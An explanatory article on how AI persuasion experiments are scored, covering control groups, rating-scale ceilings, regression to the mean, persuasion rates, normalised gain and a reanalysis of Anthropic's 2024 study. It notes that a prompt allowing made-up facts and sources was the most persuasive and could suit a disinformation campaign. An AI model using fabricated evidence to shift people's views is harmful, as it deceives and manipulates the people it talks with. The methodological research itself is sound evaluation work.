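# How starting attitudes, scale limits and choice of metric affect measurements of AI persuasiveness

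## How researchers test whether an AI model changes minds

An AI persuasion experiment measures how far a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can move people's opinions. Researchers ask a large group of people what they think of some claim, have the model argue for one side of it, and ask again. The outcome is usually a single number, such as the average change in points on a 100-point scale. Psychologists and political scientists ran similar experiments on speeches, leaflets and television advertisements long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from that work.

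Academic researchers use that number to compare models. In the second experiment of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), each participant in the chatbot group talked with one of four models, chosen at random. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures persuasion to identify the real risks instead of guessing at them, according to its *How do AI models persuade?*. AI companies have a more pressing use for the results, since they must decide whether a new model needs extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its manipulation experiments as the foundation for how it tests models such as Gemini 3 Pro, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes an exploratory risk threshold for harmful manipulation.

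### From recruitment to score

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with all the usual parts. The researchers recruited adults through Prolific, a survey website, and paid them about £12 an hour. Each participant read one of ten stances on British policy and answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100. The average of the three answers is that person's starting attitude.

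Software then randomly assigned participants to chat with an AI model instructed to win them over to the stance, with a human trying to do the same, or with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. The persuasive conversations could run from two to ten turns, and the typical one took six turns and about 14 minutes. Afterwards, everyone answered the same three questions again.

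To get the score, called the treatment effect, the researchers took the average final rating among people who had talked with the persuading model and subtracted the average among people who had the neutral chat. They also adjusted for each person's starting attitude, the issue, and how many of these conversations the person had already had, since people could take part more than once.

The choice of claims affects how persuasive a model appears. For the first set of issues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) chose stances with moderate support in opinion polls, because a model has little room to increase agreement with a claim that nearly everyone already accepts. In the 2026 experiment, elite competitive debaters, who were among the human persuaders, voted for the stances they expected to argue best. That was fair to the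 humans, but opinions on those issues were probably easier to change than opinions on a random selection of political issues would have been.

### What a rating scale can register

Most attitude questions offer five or seven options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or a slider from 0 to 100. The smallest possible move is a quarter of the range on a five-point scale, a sixth on a seven-point scale, and a hundredth on the slider.

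Someone who comes to agree slightly more with a claim can move a 0-to-100 slider from 62 to 68. On a five-point scale, the same person will probably choose "somewhat agree" both times, so the change isn't recorded. Another person, who was undecided between two options, may move a full point, a quarter of the scale's range, after an equally small change of mind. These errors partly cancel out in a large sample, so a coarse scale can still give a decent average, but it measures each person's change poorly.

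Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, report that studies in the field use 5-point, 7-point and 101-point scales (such as a 0-to-100 slider), as well as yes-or-no outcomes. They say results are hard to compare across studies partly because the studies differ in measures, models and tasks. To pool the studies, they divided each difference between groups by the spread of the answers. This puts the results in the same unit, but it cannot recover changes in attitude that a coarse scale did not record.

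Researchers can also deliberately discard detail by grouping answers into fewer categories. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* analyzed five-point answers both in their original form and collapsed into two categories. The first question in that experiment allowed no neutral answer, so every participant took a side that the model could argue against.

### Why a shift is not yet an effect

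The simplest measure of persuasion is the pre/post shift, which is a person's answer after exposure to the model minus their answer before it, with the sign set so that movement toward the model's side is positive. This shift also includes changes that have causes other than persuasion. People may have thought about the topic for the first time in years, misread the question the first time, or placed the slider carelessly.

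Suppose the average attitude score rises from 50 to 60 among people who talk with the model, and from 50 to 53 in a control group that chats about holidays. The pre/post shift in the persuaded group is 10 points, but the treatment effect is 7, because the control group's score rose by 3 points without any persuasion. Random assignment justifies the subtraction because it makes the two groups alike on average at the outset, so any influence that acts equally on both cancels out.

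Even careful readers confuse the two quantities. *Language models are persuasive*, Tom Stafford's newsletter essay about the 2025 British experiments and a related study of voters, first described the measure as a before-and-after difference. After a reader objected, Stafford added a correction in December 2025 quoting Ben Tappin, one of the lead researchers. Tappin explained that their analysis compares only final beliefs between the persuaded group and the comparison group, and uses the first ratings only to make the estimate more precise.

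The measured effect also depends on what the comparison group does. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots influence users' views on policy proposals, had its comparison group talk briefly with the chatbot about travel. Six of its twelve topics concerned how people interact with chatbots, and simply using one might change someone's opinion on those topics. If the comparison group had done nothing, the study would have attributed any such change to the chatbot's arguments.

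In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used a tougher comparison than no message at all. Their comparison group flipped over one-sided information cards, so the resulting score measures how much more persuasive a conversation with the model is than the cards. If the cards persuade people at all, this score will be smaller than one measured against no message. The same model with the same arguments could therefore look strong in one laboratory and weak in another, depending on the comparison group.

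### Asking once or asking twice

Some experiments skip the first rating. They randomly assign people to receive a message or something else, and ask for their opinion only at the end. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, call this the most common design for survey experiments in political science. Researchers can still estimate a treatment effect because random assignment makes the groups comparable.

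When researchers ask for people's views only after the argument, an earlier question can't influence the answer. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) describes three concerns about asking twice. The first question may prime people by bringing particular considerations to mind before they see the argument. People may also stick to their original answer to seem consistent, which would hide persuasion. Or they may work out what the study is about and adjust their second answer to suit, which could exaggerate persuasion.

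Asking people for their views only after a conversation gives a noisy estimate of its effect. People usually differ from one another on a political question far more than a 15-minute conversation changes any of them, and their final answers alone don't show how much they differed beforehand. According to Jordan and colleagues, an experiment that asks only afterwards needs around 1,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect one fifth the size of the typical spread in answers. An experiment that asks both before and after needs between 200 and 600, depending on how strongly the first and second answers are correlated.

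Clifford and colleagues concluded from six experiments that asking people for their attitudes before and after treatment tends to give the same results as asking only afterward. Jordan and colleagues, with larger samples, found that asking twice shrinks effects slightly. They still recommend it for most purposes, even when the two questions are close together in a short survey, because a small bias does less harm than a lot of noise. This is reassuring for AI experiments, where often only a chat separates the two questions.

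Without asking participants for their starting attitudes, researchers can measure absolute agreement, meaning the share of people who accept the claim at the end or their average final rating, but they can't tell whose attitudes changed or where those people started. The first rating also helps when participants drop out. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked their results by replacing each missing final answer with that person's first one, in effect assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind.

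### The two meanings of "baseline"

Papers on AI persuasion often use the word "baseline", and it can mean two different things. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) and *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) use "baseline attitude" to mean what a participant thought before the conversation. In the Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues use "non-AI baseline" to mean the group with the cards.

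A phrase like "ten points above baseline" can therefore mean that people ended ten points above their own earlier answer (a pre/post shift) or ten points above a different group of people (a treatment effect). A 2025 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues uses "baseline" both in the phrase "baseline attitude scale" and for a model without special training in persuasion. "Starting attitude" and "comparison condition" are clumsier terms but harder to confuse.

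### Room to move

A pupil who scores 98 out of 100 on a test can improve by at most two marks, however good the teaching. This is a ceiling effect, which occurs when answers are already so near the top of a scale that they have little room to rise. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale, as when a model argues against a claim that most participants already reject outright.

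Headroom is the distance between a person's starting attitude and the end of the scale toward which the model argues. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who starts at 80 has 20 points of headroom if the model argues for the claim and 80 points if it argues against it. A researcher can therefore change the headroom for the same participants by switching the side the model argues.

In the British experiment with human and AI persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that AI's advantage over the humans was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of starting agreement and 3.7 points for people at the 75th. They note that this difference may partly reflect less room for change among people who already agreed. Supporters may also have heard the best arguments before, leaving a skilled persuader with little new to offer them, and a longer scale would not change that. Both explanations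 would produce much the same pattern, so we cannot distinguish them by comparing subgroups.

### Changes that persuasion did not cause

A patient with an alarmingly high blood pressure reading will usually have a lower one next time, even without treatment. *Implementation Science Workshop*, an article about patients who use health care very heavily, explains this effect, which is called regression to the mean. Any measurement includes some chance variation, and an extreme reading was probably taken when that variation was unusually large, which is unlikely to happen twice in a row.

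A persuasion study can overstate an AI model's effect if researchers select people for a strong first answer. Among everyone who rates a claim at 90 or above, some hold that view and some moved the slider further than they meant to. The second group will tend to give a lower rating the next time, and if the model has argued against the claim in the meantime, the drop looks like persuasion. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that people easily mistake this movement for a programme's effect when there is no equivalent comparison group. To be equivalent, the comparison group must have been selected in the same way, so that its ratings drift by the same amount.

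Demand characteristics, cues that lead participants to answer as they think the researchers want, are harder to subtract. Someone who rates a claim, spends 15 minutes with a partner who plainly wants them to accept it, and then rates it again can guess which result the researchers would like. Someone who has been chatting about travel gets no such hint, so the comparison condition doesn't cancel this bias, and some of it ends up in the treatment effect. Using one-sided cards as the comparison, like those in the Google DeepMind experiments, may remove more of the bias because the cards also hint at the desired answer.

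### How long it lasts

The effect of a conversation on people's opinions may fade over time. Durability is the share of the immediate treatment effect that remains at a later measurement. In a hypothetical case where a conversation produces an effect of 10 points on the day and 4 points a month later, its durability is 40 percent.

Researchers also have to contact the comparison group again, because opinions drift over a month for many reasons. Some participants don't respond to the second invitation, and they may differ from those who do. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. They recalculated the immediate effect using only the conversations of people who had returned, so that the early and late figures covered the same conversations.

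## One set of answers, scored in several ways

The formula researchers choose for scoring the answers can determine which of two models looks more persuasive. In a constructed example, three equal-sized groups of people initially rate a claim at 20, 45 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, where anyone above 50 counts as agreeing. Two imaginary models argue for the claim, each to a separate audience with this same mix of starting attitudes. A control group with the same mix chats about something else, and its ratings don't change.

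| Starting attitude | After model A | After model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44 | 23 |
| 45 | 48 | 54 |
| 90 | 90 | 96 |

Model A shifts the firmest opponents a lot and everyone else hardly at all, while Model B shifts everyone a little. Because the control group's answers don't change, each model's average pre/post shift is also its treatment effect, so any disagreement between the scores below comes only from the formulas.

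| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 9 points | 6 points |
| Mean shift among people who first disagreed | 13.5 points | 6 points |
| Share agreeing afterwards | one third | two thirds |
| Persuasion rate | 0% | 50% |
| Normalised gain, averaged over people | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Normalised gain, from group means | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Each model is more persuasive on three of the six scores. Laboratories also use other scores. Google DeepMind uses odds ratios, and OpenAI uses the probability that a model's argument ranks above a human's.

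### Points moved and people won over

The mean shift is the sum of everyone's changes divided by the number of people. With groups of equal size, it is (24 + 3 + 0) ÷ 3 = 9 points for model A and (3 + 9 + 6) ÷ 3 = 6 points for model B. A point counts the same anywhere on the scale, so moving someone from 20 to 30 scores as much as moving someone from 45 to 55, though only the second person has changed sides.

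Averaging only over people who initially disagreed widens model A's lead, because it leaves out the supporters, whom model A did not move. A researcher who worries more about AI winning over opponents than about it hardening existing views would prefer this score. However, selecting people by their first answer can bias the score through regression to the mean.

Counting who agrees afterwards puts model B ahead instead. Model A moved its firmest opponents 24 points, but only to 44, which still counts as disagreeing. Model B moved the people who started at 45 only nine points, but that was enough for them to count as agreeing. The result depends heavily on the cutoff. If anyone above 43 counted as agreeing, model A would have converted a third of its audience and model B nobody. The average final rating, the other form of absolute agreement, doesn't depend on a cutoff, and it puts model A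 ahead again, at 61 against 58.

Which score is more useful depends on what happens next. If a referendum were held the following day and people voted as they had answered, model B would have gained a third of the electorate and model A nothing. If people are going to hear more arguments next week, model A's effect may be more valuable. Everyone in its audience is now at 44 or above, so another seven points each would win over all of them.

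### The persuasion rate

The share who agree afterwards includes people who agreed all along. In the example, model A's one third consists entirely of the original supporters. The persuasion rate removes them by dividing the rise in agreement by the share of people who would not have agreed anyway:

persuasion rate = (share agreeing with the model − share agreeing in the control group) ÷ (1 − share agreeing in the control group)

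For model B this is (2/3 − 1/3) ÷ (1 − 1/3), or 50 percent. For model A the numerator is zero.

The measure dates from 2007, when DellaVigna and Kaplan studied the spread of a conservative American news channel in *The Fox News Effect*. By the 2000 presidential election, some towns had Fox News on cable and others did not, largely by accident. Comparing 9,256 towns, they found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points where the channel was available. Most people in those towns never watched it, so DellaVigna and Kaplan divided the gain in votes by the gain in viewers, with a correction for people who would have voted Republican regardless.

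The estimated share of non-Republican viewers whom Fox News convinced to vote Republican depended on who counted as a viewer. It was 3 to 8 percent when viewers included everyone who remembered watching in the past week. It rose to 11 to 28 percent when they included only people whose viewing diary showed at least half an hour, because the same number of votes was divided by a smaller audience.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, used the persuasion rate to compare studies of advertising, voting, charity and investment. Their formula has an extra term for exposure, since many people never see a leaflet or a broadcast. In their example, a mailing raises turnout by one percentage point but reaches only 10 percent of voters, and 80 percent would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is then 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 50 percent. In an AI experiment where everyone assigned to the model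 actually talks with it, the exposure term equals one and drops out.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow derive the formula by assuming that exposure is random and that the message has the same chance of convincing each person who isn't yet convinced. The second assumption fails for model B, which convinced everyone who started at 45 and nobody who started at 20. Its rate of 50 percent is correct as an average but doesn't describe either group. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also caution that the rate varies with the quality of the message and the audience's prior beliefs, so it is not a "deep parameter", meaning a fixed property of a kind of message.

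Their survey contains a real case where the ranking reverses. A clothing retailer sent some customers 17 catalogues over eight months and others 12. Among infrequent customers, the extra catalogues raised the share who bought anything from 33.9 to 36.7 percent, a gain of 2.8 points. Among frequent customers, the share rose from 66.8 to 69.1 percent, a smaller gain of 2.3 points. But a much smaller share of frequent customers was left to persuade, so their persuasion rate was higher, at 6.9 percent against 4.2 percent for infrequent customers.

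Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, define the persuasion rate more precisely as the probability that someone acts with the message, given that they would not have acted without it. They show that the version with an exposure term does not in general give this probability for any real population, and that its usual approximation can exceed 100 percent. When everyone assigned to the message receives it, the simple formula is exact, as long as the message stops nobody from acting who would have acted without it.

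That condition matters for political arguments, which can annoy people. Suppose half of a group of 100 people would agree with a claim without hearing a model's argument. The model persuades 15 of the opponents but turns five of the supporters against the claim, so 60 people now agree. The formula gives (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 20 percent, although the model persuaded 15 of 50 opponents, or 30 percent. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, prove that when an argument turns some people against a claim and the average effect is not negative, the ratio is a lower bound on the true rate.

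They also define a backward persuasion rate, which measures what fraction of the people who agree after hearing the message would not have agreed otherwise. The numerator is the same rise in agreement, but the denominator is the share who agree at the end. For the catalogues, this is about 7.6 percent for infrequent customers (2.8 ÷ 36.7) and 3.3 percent for frequent ones (2.3 ÷ 69.1), which reverses the order once more. A campaign deciding whom to contact would want the ordinary rate, and a regulator estimating how many of a product's supporters owe their opinion to an AI model would want the backward one.

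### Normalised gain

Normalised gain handles limited room in a different way, by dividing each change by the headroom that was available:

normalised gain = (final answer − starting attitude) ÷ (100 − starting attitude)

The measure is best known from physics teaching. *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998) used it to compare 62 introductory courses, which had 6,542 students in total. Some classes started out knowing much more mechanics than others, and Hake wanted a score that would not penalise them for having less left to learn.

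Model A moves people who start at 20 up by 24 of the 80 points available to them, a gain of 0.30. Its gains for the other two groups are 0.05 and 0, so its average is 0.12. Model B's gains are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.60, for an average of 0.27. Model B leads because of the supporters, who moved from 90 to 96 and so gained 6 of the 10 points available to them. Without them, model A would lead by 0.18 to 0.10.

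Researchers can also divide the average gain by the average headroom. PhysPort's *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers, calls this the "gain of averages", as opposed to the "average of gains". The audience in the example starts at an average of 51.7, which leaves 48.3 points of headroom. Model A therefore scores 9 ÷ 48.3, or 0.19, and model B scores 6 ÷ 48.3, or 0.12.

The two calculations disagree because the average of gains counts everybody equally, while the gain of averages in effect weights people by their headroom. People who start at 20 contribute 55 percent of the gain of averages, and those who start at 90 contribute only 7 percent. When two models face audiences with the same average starting attitude, the gain of averages ranks them in the same order as mean shift, because it divides both shifts by the same number.

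Physics teachers can usually ignore the difference. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, calculated the score in three ways for a large set of American science and mathematics courses and found correlations of at least 0.93 between the results. PhysPort likewise reports that the two averages are close in large classes. In the constructed example, though, the two methods would rank different models first even with a million people in each audience, because starting attitudes run from one end of the scale to the other and the models succeed at different points along it.

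People who start near the top of the scale can also distort the average of gains. Someone who falls from 98 to 90 has lost eight points with a headroom of two, for a score of −4. That cancels the scores of 40 people who each moved a tenth of the way to the top. Someone who starts at 100 has no score, because the formula divides by zero. Nissen and colleagues describe an alternative, normalised change, which uses separate rules for rises and falls and keeps every score between −1 and 1. They had also removed suspiciously large drops from their data, which probably made the methods agree more closely.

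### One model, two audiences

The audience can affect a persuasiveness score as much as the formula does. Suppose a model closes a fifth of the distance between each listener's starting attitude and 100. People who start at 30 have 70 points of headroom and move 14 points, while people who start at 80 have 20 points of headroom and move 4. A laboratory that recruited the sceptical group would find the model three and a half times as persuasive by mean shift as a laboratory that recruited the friendly one. Both would measure a normalised gain of 0.2.

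The persuasion rate changes more abruptly. With this model, anyone who starts above 37.5 ends up past the midpoint, so an audience that starts at 30 has a persuasion rate of zero and one that starts at 40 has a rate of 100 percent. An audience that starts at 80 has no rate, because nobody is left to convince. Real audiences are more mixed, which smooths out these jumps, but the rate still depends a good deal on how many people start just below the midpoint.

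Normalised gain suits this example only because the imaginary model shifts attitudes in proportion to headroom. Another model might add four points to everyone's score. Its mean shift would be the same for both audiences, but its normalised gain would be 0.06 among people who start at 30 and 0.20 among people who start at 80. Choosing between the two formulas therefore requires an assumption about how persuasion varies with starting attitude. Researchers can test that assumption by reporting the treatment effect separately for people who started at different points.

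### Dividing by the spread of answers

Neither approach helps when studies use different kinds of scale. There, researchers divide by the spread of the answers, as Hölbling and colleagues did, to get a standardised effect, usually Cohen's d:

d = (average with the model − average in the control group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread around their average. In the constructed example, the control group's answers have a standard deviation of 29 points, which gives d = 0.31 for model A and 0.21 for model B.

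Dividing by the standard deviation makes the score depend on who is in the sample. A six-point effect is a d of 0.2 if the audience's answers have a standard deviation of 30, and 0.4 if the standard deviation is 15. A study that recruits only undecided people, or asks about an issue on which most people hold similar views, will report a larger d for the same change in points.

A persuader can also change the spread of answers. Model A pulled its firmest opponents toward the middle, which reduced the standard deviation in its audience from 29 to 21. Researchers commonly calculate d using the combined spread of the two groups they compare, which here raises model A's d to 0.36 and leaves model B's at about 0.20.

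The difference is much bigger if researchers divide by the spread of people's changes instead of the spread of their answers. Model B's changes of 3, 9 and 6 points are fairly even, with a standard deviation of only 2.4, so its score becomes 2.4. Model A's changes are very uneven, so its score is 0.84. Model B is now far ahead only because it moved people more consistently. Noise in real answers would lower both scores, but the example shows why standardised effects are comparable only if researchers calculate them in the same way, as Nissen and colleagues point out.

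Nissen and colleagues also tested whether d and normalised gain lead to the same conclusions. They used scores from 4,551 students in 89 courses and calculated normalised gain from course averages. The two metrics had a correlation of 0.75, so they shared 56 percent of their variance. The researchers also compared men's and women's gains in 43 courses. Men gained more than women in 33 of these courses when measured by normalised gain, and in 22 when measured by d. Men had started with higher scores in 41 of the 43.

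Nissen and colleagues conclude that normalised gain is biased in favour of groups that start with high scores. The metrics clearly disagree, but it is harder to say which one is wrong. Well-prepared students may really learn a larger share of the material they don't yet know, in which case their higher normalised gain would reflect a real difference. Nissen and colleagues also cite one earlier paper that found a bias toward high starting scores and another that found a bias toward low ones.

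### Seven studies in one number

The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies comparing language models with human persuaders. None of the seven reported a standardised effect, so the researchers calculated the effects from averages, standard deviations and test statistics. They left out four other studies that lacked the necessary figures. This gave 12 estimates from 17,422 participants.

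The pooled difference between models and humans was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers are as spread out as in the constructed example, 0.02 is about half a point on a 100-point scale. A difference near zero means that the models persuaded about as well as the humans did, but it doesn't measure how much either of them persuaded anyone.

The 12 estimates measure different things. One is the share of quiz takers who went along with the persuader. Others are changes in attitude, support for a policy, and stated intentions. Two come from a study of vaccination messages that measured perceived message effectiveness, which is how persuasive readers judged a message to be. A reader can give a message the top rating without changing their mind. Where a study reported several outcomes, Hölbling and colleagues chose the one closest to a change in belief or behaviour,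 but for the vaccination study they had only the readers' judgements.

They estimated that about 76 percent of the variation among the results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. They then tested whether these differences could be explained by the choice of model, the subject matter, or whether people had a conversation or read a single message. None of these factors made a statistically significant difference on its own, but analysed together they accounted for 82 percent of the variation between studies.

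There are good reasons to distrust the second, joint analysis. When message format was analysed on its own, single messages did worse than conversations by 0.05, but in the joint analysis the gap was 0.49. The joint analysis also found the GPT-3 family more persuasive, relative to humans, than the newer GPT-4 family. Hölbling and colleagues warn that with only 12 estimates and several explanatory factors, the statistical model may be fitting noise.

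The pooled analysis did not test the outcome measure as an explanation, and these studies could hardly have shown whether it was one. The quiz study was the only one to measure compliance and the only one to use Claude Sonnet 3.5. Perceived effectiveness was measured only with GPT-3 and only on vaccination. If those studies gave unusual results, nobody could tell from the pooled data whether the model, the topic or the measure was responsible.

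The choice of measure alone could change which persuader appears more effective. Suppose that model A in the constructed example is an AI, model B is a human persuader, and two laboratories both obtain exactly the answers in the table. One laboratory publishes average ratings, which a meta-analyst converts into a standardised difference of 0.12 in favour of the AI. The other publishes the share who agree, which converts to a standardised difference of 0.71 in favour of the human.

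## Anthropic's 2024 study and the top of a seven-point scale

In April 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, by Esin Durmus and colleagues. They scored each model by the average change in readers' agreement with a claim, measured on a seven-point scale. Readers who already agree with a claim can't move far up such a short scale, so the study illustrates how the top of the scale can limit a model's score. Anthropic also released the individual ratings, which other researchers have since reanalysed.

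The study had 3,832 participants and covered 28 topics on which Anthropic expected few people to have settled views, such as content moderation and ethical guidelines for space exploration. For each topic, the researchers wrote one claim in favour and one against, 56 in all. They assigned three people to defend each claim in about 250 words and promised a bonus to the most persuasive author. Five Claude models wrote arguments of about the same length for the same claims.

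Each model wrote arguments from four prompts: one for a case that would convince a doubter, one for the rhetoric of an expert persuasive writer, one for logical reasoning, and one that allowed made-up facts and sources. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read an argument for it, and then rated it again. Three people read each argument, and its score was their average final rating minus their average initial rating. A model's score was the average over all its arguments.

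Newer models scored higher. Among the smaller, cheaper models, Claude 3 Haiku beat Claude Instant 1.2, and among the larger ones, Claude 3 Opus beat Claude 2, which beat Claude 1.3. Human writers scored highest, but the gap between them and Opus was not statistically significant.

That is weaker than showing that Opus and the humans were equally persuasive. If each model wrote one argument per claim with each prompt, Opus received 672 ratings and the human writers 504. If individual changes had a standard deviation of about one point, any gap smaller than about 0.12 points would not have been statistically significant, and Anthropic's correction for multiple comparisons raised that threshold further. Most readers moved by one point or not at all, so a gap of 0.12 points is larger than it sounds on a seven-point scale.

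Averaging over the four prompts also probably understated how persuasive a determined user could make Opus. The deceptive prompt was the most persuasive overall, and someone running a disinformation campaign would use the best prompt available instead of a mixture. Anthropic noted that its human writers might have had no training in persuasion, so experts could have beaten both them and Opus. Models have improved a great deal since, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that models are now more persuasive than skilled and well-rewarded people.

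### Readers with no room to move

A reader who starts at 6 on Anthropic's scale can rise by one point at most, and a reader who starts at 7 can't rise at all. If every reader started at 7, no argument could score above zero, and any reader who moved down would bring the score below zero.

The table shows how this affects the mean shift produced by two hypothetical arguments with three audiences. If the scale allowed it, the weaker argument would raise every reader's rating by one point and the stronger by two.

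| Audience | Start at 7 | Start at 6 | Start at 5 or lower | Weaker argument | Stronger argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 5% | 15% | 80% | 0.95 | 1.75 |
| Mixed | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| Friendly | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The stronger argument is twice as good by construction, but it scores only a fifth higher with the friendly audience. That 0.1-point gap would be too small to reach statistical significance in a study of Anthropic's size. A ceiling can therefore make two persuaders look equal when they aren't. It can also reverse their order if their audiences differ, since the weaker argument scores 0.95 with sceptics and the stronger one scores only 0.60 with the friendly audience.

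Such a reversal is unlikely in Anthropic's overall ranking, because each model's score averages several hundred ratings and the mix of starting attitudes was probably similar across models. The scores of individual arguments are much less reliable, because each argument had only three readers. If two of them started at 7, the argument had little chance of a good score.

Anthropic's chart of how much people changed from each starting rating gives percentages within each group but not the groups' sizes, so it doesn't show how much the ceiling lowered the overall average. In *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the released ratings while testing a method for analysing persuasive language, and found that 97 percent of readers who started at the strongest agreement stayed there. These readers could only stay or fall, so their average change was slightly negative. If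 a fifth of an audience starts at 7, the overall mean shift will be about a fifth lower than the mean shift among the rest of the audience.

Of the readers who started at the strongest disagreement, 74.4 percent also stayed where they were. A lack of room can't explain this, because these readers could have moved up six points, more than anyone else. Firm opponents may be hard to persuade, or some may have become a little less hostile without reaching 2. A scale that ends at "completely oppose" puts mild and furious opponents in the same category, so it can miss changes in attitude at the bottom as well as at the top.

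Gong and colleagues excluded readers who started at 1 or 7 because of floor and ceiling effects. They then counted a reader as persuaded if the rating rose by more than one point. A reader who starts at 6 can rise by only one point, so excluding those at 7 just lowered the ceiling to 6.

### A control about the freezing point of water

Anthropic's scores are pre/post shifts, because no group of readers rated the same claims twice without reading an argument for them. As a control, Claude 2 instead wrote arguments against indisputable facts, such as the temperature at which water freezes, and people rated the facts before and after reading the arguments. The average change was close to zero, so Anthropic concluded that the control had worked.

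The control is good evidence that most participants were paying attention. Nearly everyone presumably started at or near 7 on these facts, so people who clicked at random the second time would have pulled the average down. Claude was arguing for lower ratings, so the ratings also had plenty of room to move.

However, people know when water freezes and will give the same answer no matter how often researchers ask. They may not know what they think about ethics in space, so considering that question again could change their answer even if the argument in between was worthless. Wanting to please the researchers could also change it, since it is easier to shift an opinion than to deny a fact. Anthropic suspected that some participants exaggerated their shifts for this reason, and its control would probably not have detected the exaggeration.

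A better control would have used the same 56 claims but given readers 250 words on an unrelated topic. Without that control, nobody can tell how much of Opus's score came from persuasion. The ranking is more trustworthy than the scores, because influences unrelated to the argument should raise every writer's score equally, as long as each writer's arguments went to similar readers.

### Sticking to the first answer

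Anthropic also worried that its scores might be too low because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already given. Someone who has just chosen 3 may move only to 4 after reading an argument that would otherwise have moved them to 5. Anthropic noted that most readers in the study either didn't change their rating or raised it by one point.

Anchoring and a ceiling both shrink measured change, but a ceiling affects people near the top of the scale, while anchoring should also hold back people at 2 or 3, who have plenty of room to move up. Small changes among those people don't prove that anchoring occurred, because the arguments may just not have been very convincing. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need another group that rated the claims only after reading the arguments. In survey experiments with such groups, Jordan and colleagues found that asking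 twice shrinks effects only slightly, which suggests that the problem is modest.

Other patterns are easy to mistake for anchoring. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people and language models rated the plausibility of answers to questions on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after reading a written rationale. The higher the first rating, the smaller the change, which the paper describes as a strong anchoring effect. Limited headroom would produce the same pattern, because an answer rated 5 can't go up. Regression to the mean would also produce it. The anchoring that worried Anthropic would make changes small from every starting point.

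### Ways to make room

Researchers can reduce ceiling effects by choosing claims with middling support, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in 2025 using opinion polls. Anthropic instead looked for topics on which opinions would be malleable, which doesn't guarantee middling support. Few people have firm views about whether governments should regulate emotional AI companions, one of Anthropic's claims, but most might still say "probably" and start at 5 or 6. Some topics are unpolarised because nearly everyone agrees about them. However, results from claims with middling support may not apply to the many real disputes in which one side starts well ahead.

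Anthropic's other precaution, arguing both sides of every topic, reduces the loss from the ceiling but doesn't remove it. Suppose everyone starts at 6 on the claim in favour and at 2 on the claim against, and a model's arguments can move people by two points. The model gains one point on the first claim and two on the second, for an average of 1.5. On a topic where everyone starts at 4, the same model would average 2. Arguing both sides halves the loss in this case.

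In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) chose which side GPT-5 would argue based on each participant's starting attitude. Participants rated a proposition such as "Social media are making people stupid" from 0 to 100 and then talked with GPT-5, which argued for the proposition if their rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise. Every participant could therefore move at least 50 points in the direction GPT-5 argued.

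This design can't measure how well a model strengthens views that people already hold. It also makes regression to the mean look like persuasion, because GPT-5 always argued toward the middle of the scale. The study therefore needed a control group, in which people rated one proposition and chatted about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats. The persuasive conversations moved people significantly more than these chats did, whether people typed or spoke, and whether the proposition was a standard one or concerned a decision in their own lives. But only nine of the 171 conversations in this analysis were controls. Moore and colleagues also collected data from some of the groups at different times and advise caution in comparing them.

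Moore and colleagues asked people for their opinion at the beginning, after every message from GPT-5, and at the end. About half of the participants hardly changed their minds. The others shifted a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back, so a study that asked only at the end would have missed the peak. However, frequent questions may make anchoring worse, and the researchers acknowledge that repeated asking can encourage people to keep their answers stable.

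A finer scale can record smaller changes, but it still has a maximum. In five experiments about deeply held views, participants described a political issue important to them, most often abortion, health care, guns, immigration or the environment. In four of the experiments, between 85 and 89 percent gave the highest possible answer on a seven-point scale before reading any arguments. When the same people rated their certainty from 0 to 100, between 64 and 70 percent chose exactly 100. The researchers wanted to know whether hearing the other side strengthens people's views, but most participants could not report a stronger view because they had started at the top of the scale.

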